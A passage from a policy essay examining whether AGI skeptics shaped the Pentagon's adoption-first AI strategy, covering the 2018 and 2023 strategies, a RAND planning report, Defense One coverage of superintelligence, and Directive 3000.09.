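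Counting Michael as an AGI skeptic would exaggerate the skeptics' influence. He agrees with some of them that fear of catastrophe is overdone, but he disagrees with those who say the models are too unreliable to justify more military freedom. Dismissing the danger of a very capable model also makes it more important to be right about the safeguards.

### Influence or coincidence

The Pentagon was fielding current AI quickly and leaving AGI out of its main strategy before the skeptics argued for doing so. This weakens the best case for their influence, which is that the Pentagon adopted much of their program. Its first AI strategy, from 2018, already called for faster adoption, and Shanahan's Joint AI Center was responsible for carrying it out. The department's November 2023 strategy had the word "adoption" in its title. Horowitz and Kahn wrote "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" almost two years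 later.

Adoption also has powerful supporters who don't care about the AGI debate. Commanders want tools they can use now, and the companies want customers. Officials want progress they can report, such as 1.5 million people with chatbot accounts, which is hard to do for AGI because it has no agreed definition. The Pentagon would probably have chosen an adoption-first policy even if none of the skeptics had published anything.

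The evidence of influence would be stronger if officials cited the skeptics, or changed a policy against the industry's wishes soon after a skeptic criticized it. Congress dropped AGI from the name of the Pentagon's steering committee but not from its duties, and no public explanation credits the skeptics for the change.

The skeptics' ideas may have had more effect on how researchers plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", which assumes that nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. RAND recommends keeping options open by overhauling security institutions, spreading AI literacy, improving the government's insight into frontier systems and preparing for emergencies. Horowitz and Kahn want some of the same things. But RAND treats superintelligence as a transition the country has to survive, so it has accepted the skeptics'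 uncertainty but not their advice to focus elsewhere.

Coverage in the press that defense officials read has changed too. In September 2026, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in *Defense One*, explained the original meaning of the term. Two months later, Croxton covered experts who thought superintelligence in that sense might arrive within a year. Officials were likely to read such coverage, but it isn't evidence of how many of them believed it.

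Horowitz's work on Directive 3000.09 is still the clearest case of a skeptic shaping policy, but it may not last. The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, less than four years after the overhaul he helped lead.
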